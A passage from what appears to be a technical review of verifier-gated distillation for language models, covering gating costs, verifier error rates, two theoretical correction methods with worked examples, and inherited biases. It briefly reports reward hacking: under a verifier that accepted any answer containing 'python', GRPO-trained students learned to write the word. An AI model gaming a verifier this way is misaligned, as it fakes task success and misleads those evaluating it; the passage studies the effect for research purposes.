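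The order supports the idea, but the differences are small and sensitive to the settings. Accuracy was 10.94% when the program required two tokens in a row instead of four, and 10.27% when it required eight. Cho and colleagues compared these settings on the same test they used for the main result, which tends to make the chosen setting look better.

A pass is also imperfect evidence of recovery, because the teacher has the solution in its prompt and may copy the final answer without correcting the student's working. Running the same check on a separate teacher that has not seen the solution would avoid this problem.

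### What the verifier costs

Gating tends to remove the teacher from the hardest prompts, where the student most needs help. In Zhang, Sun and colleagues' maths runs, GRPO took over whenever the teacher failed its test. On those prompts, all four of the student's answers were wrong in 19% of groups at 4B and 10% at 35B. The student learns nothing from such groups under GRPO, as *DiffGate* (2026) also notes.

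This could be much worse on harder problems. If a student solves a problem one time in ten, all four of its attempts will fail 66% of the time. Being too strict about the teacher also does harm. When the test used five teacher answers, the 4B student scored 58.0% on the HMMT maths competition if three had to be right, but 52.0% if all five did. Plain distillation scored 54.3%.

The extra computing is often modest. Zhang, Sun and colleagues ran the teacher's test answers on GPUs that would otherwise have been waiting for the student, and training steps took 5.9% longer in a 35B code run. Gan and colleagues reused probabilities that distillation had already calculated, which added about 2% to training time. The recovery check can require more computing. In Cho and colleagues' setup, the student wrote at most 2,048 tokens per problem, but the teacher's continuation could run to 8,192, or 12,288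 for the largest model.

Plain on-policy distillation doesn't use a verifier, so adding one can pass new errors on to the student. In prompt-level gating, random errors do limited harm if the verifier is fairly strict. A verifier that randomly rejects 10% of right answers will still pass a perfect teacher on 97% of prompts. But if the verifier always rejects a certain notation, the teacher fails on every prompt where it uses that notation. A lenient verifier that accepts 33.6% of wrong answers, like the model verifier in the previous section, would pass an always-wrong teacher on 26% of prompts.

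The teacher may also protect the student from some of the verifier's weaknesses. For example, when the verifier accepted any answer containing "python", GRPO taught students to write the word. Under Lin and colleagues' rule, the word becomes more likely only where the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, so its probability should stop rising once it matches the teacher's. This limit doesn't apply to prompts that fall back to GRPO. A direct test would add known errors to the verifier, as in the decimal-arithmetic experiments, and compare GRPO with each kind of gate.

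### Correcting a teacher without verified answers in the target domain

A developer may be able to check answers in one domain (the source) but not in the domain where the student will work (the target). Two theoretical proposals use the source domain to correct the teacher's errors in the target domain.

Yamamoto and Wainwright's remedy, mentioned in the first section, has the teacher estimate the student's errors. The source data are inputs $x_i$ with known answers $y_i$, while the target data are inputs $\tilde{x}_j$ without answers. With a squared-error loss, each round has three steps. The program first calculates the current student's errors on the source data, $e_i = f(x_i) - y_i$. It then refits the teacher to predict those errors:

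$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_{g} \sum_i \big(e_i - g(x_i)\big)^2.$$

Finally, it subtracts the predicted errors from the student's outputs on the target inputs and fits the student to the result:

$$f_{\text{new}} = \arg\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{2\eta}\sum_j \Big(f_{\text{old}}(\tilde{x}_j) - \eta\,\hat{g}(\tilde{x}_j) - f(\tilde{x}_j)\Big)^2 + \mathrm{Pen}(f).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\mathrm{Pen}(f)$ is a penalty that keeps the student simple. The rounds continue until the student stops changing.

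Suppose the true rule is $y = x + 10$, and the teacher gets the slope right but recovers only 80% of any constant. When fitted to the answers, the teacher predicts $x + 8$. A student that matches the teacher also learns $x + 8$, and it stays 2 too low no matter how much data it is trained on. Suppose the teacher instead estimates that student's error. The true error is −2 and the teacher predicts −1.6, so with $\eta = 1$ and no penalty the student becomes $x + 9.6$. The next two rounds give $x + 9.92$ and $x + 9.984$.

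This works because the teacher's mistake shrinks along with the error it is estimating. It would not work for the parcel guesser that adds 2 kg to every guess, because that teacher would also add 2 kg to each estimated error, and the student would end up 2 kg too low instead of 2 kg too high.

The earlier guarantee that the student's error falls at the best achievable rate applies when the student and teacher both use kernel ridge regression, a form of kernel regression that penalises complexity. The teacher's penalty can stay fixed at a bad value, but the developer must be able to tune the student's. The relation between inputs and answers must be the same in both domains, but the inputs may be distributed differently. The method also needs a teacher the developer can refit every round, which rules out a commercial language model behind an API.

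Hu, Zhang and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Iterative Calibration and Learning*, adapt the idea to models that write token by token. Their verifier scores answers only to source questions, and the program repeats these steps:

1. The teacher writes an answer to a source question. At one random position, the student proposes an alternative token.
2. A pretrained reference model chooses between the two tokens according to its own probabilities and finishes the answer.
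3. The verifier gives the answer a reward $R$ between 0 and 1. The program keeps the comparison with probability $e^{(R-1)/\lambda}$, so it always keeps right answers and discards many wrong ones.
4. An adjustable copy of the teacher learns to predict the chosen token from the comparisons that remain.
5. The student writes answers to target questions and trains to match the adjusted teacher.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the reference model gives two tokens equal probability. It finishes correctly 80% of the time after token A and 30% of the time after token B. The program keeps every right answer and 14% of the wrong ones, so A makes up about 68% of the comparisons that remain. The adjusted teacher therefore learns to rate A above B, even if the original teacher rated B higher.

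Hu, Zhang and Simchi-Levi prove that the student approaches the best student in its class, where "best" means earning a high reward on target questions without moving too far from the reference model. They also construct a case in which direct matching never approaches that best student, even though the teacher is better than every student in the class.

Both results assume simple models whose preferences are weighted sums of fixed features. The crucial condition is that the same weights describe the best behaviour on both source and target questions. For example, if a developer can check answers in English but not in Swahili, the correction learned in English must also be right for Swahili. When this is only roughly true, the guarantee includes an extra error term. The source comparisons must also contain enough information to determine all the weights, and the best student must be unique.

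### Biases that a correctness check misses

These papers mainly measure accuracy, and none reports a test for inherited biases such as stereotypes, refusal habits or stock phrases. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that students may inherit biases from the underlying models, but their closest measure of this is accuracy for each language.

The little other evidence there is suggests that students still pick up a teacher's habits under reward gating. The students' answers grew steadily longer, which Akhondzadeh and colleagues attribute to imitating a wordier teacher. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, the student scored 52.12% before training, 46.28% after plain distillation and 48.60% with the gate, so the gate prevented about 40% of the loss.

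There is also little reason to expect these methods to remove a habit that is equally common in right and wrong answers. Suppose the teacher often opens with a stock phrase. Lin and colleagues' rule makes the phrase more likely whenever the student uses it in a right answer and the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does. The rule doesn't make the phrase less likely when it appears in a wrong answer, so the student's use of it drifts towards the teacher's level.

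Shi and colleagues' method could even exaggerate the habit. In the two-token example, if the student originally used a phrase 20% of the time and the teacher uses it 50% of the time, the target would be 59%. This target applies whenever the verifier fully agrees with the teacher, and also in the 65% of groups where the verifier's verdicts are all the same.
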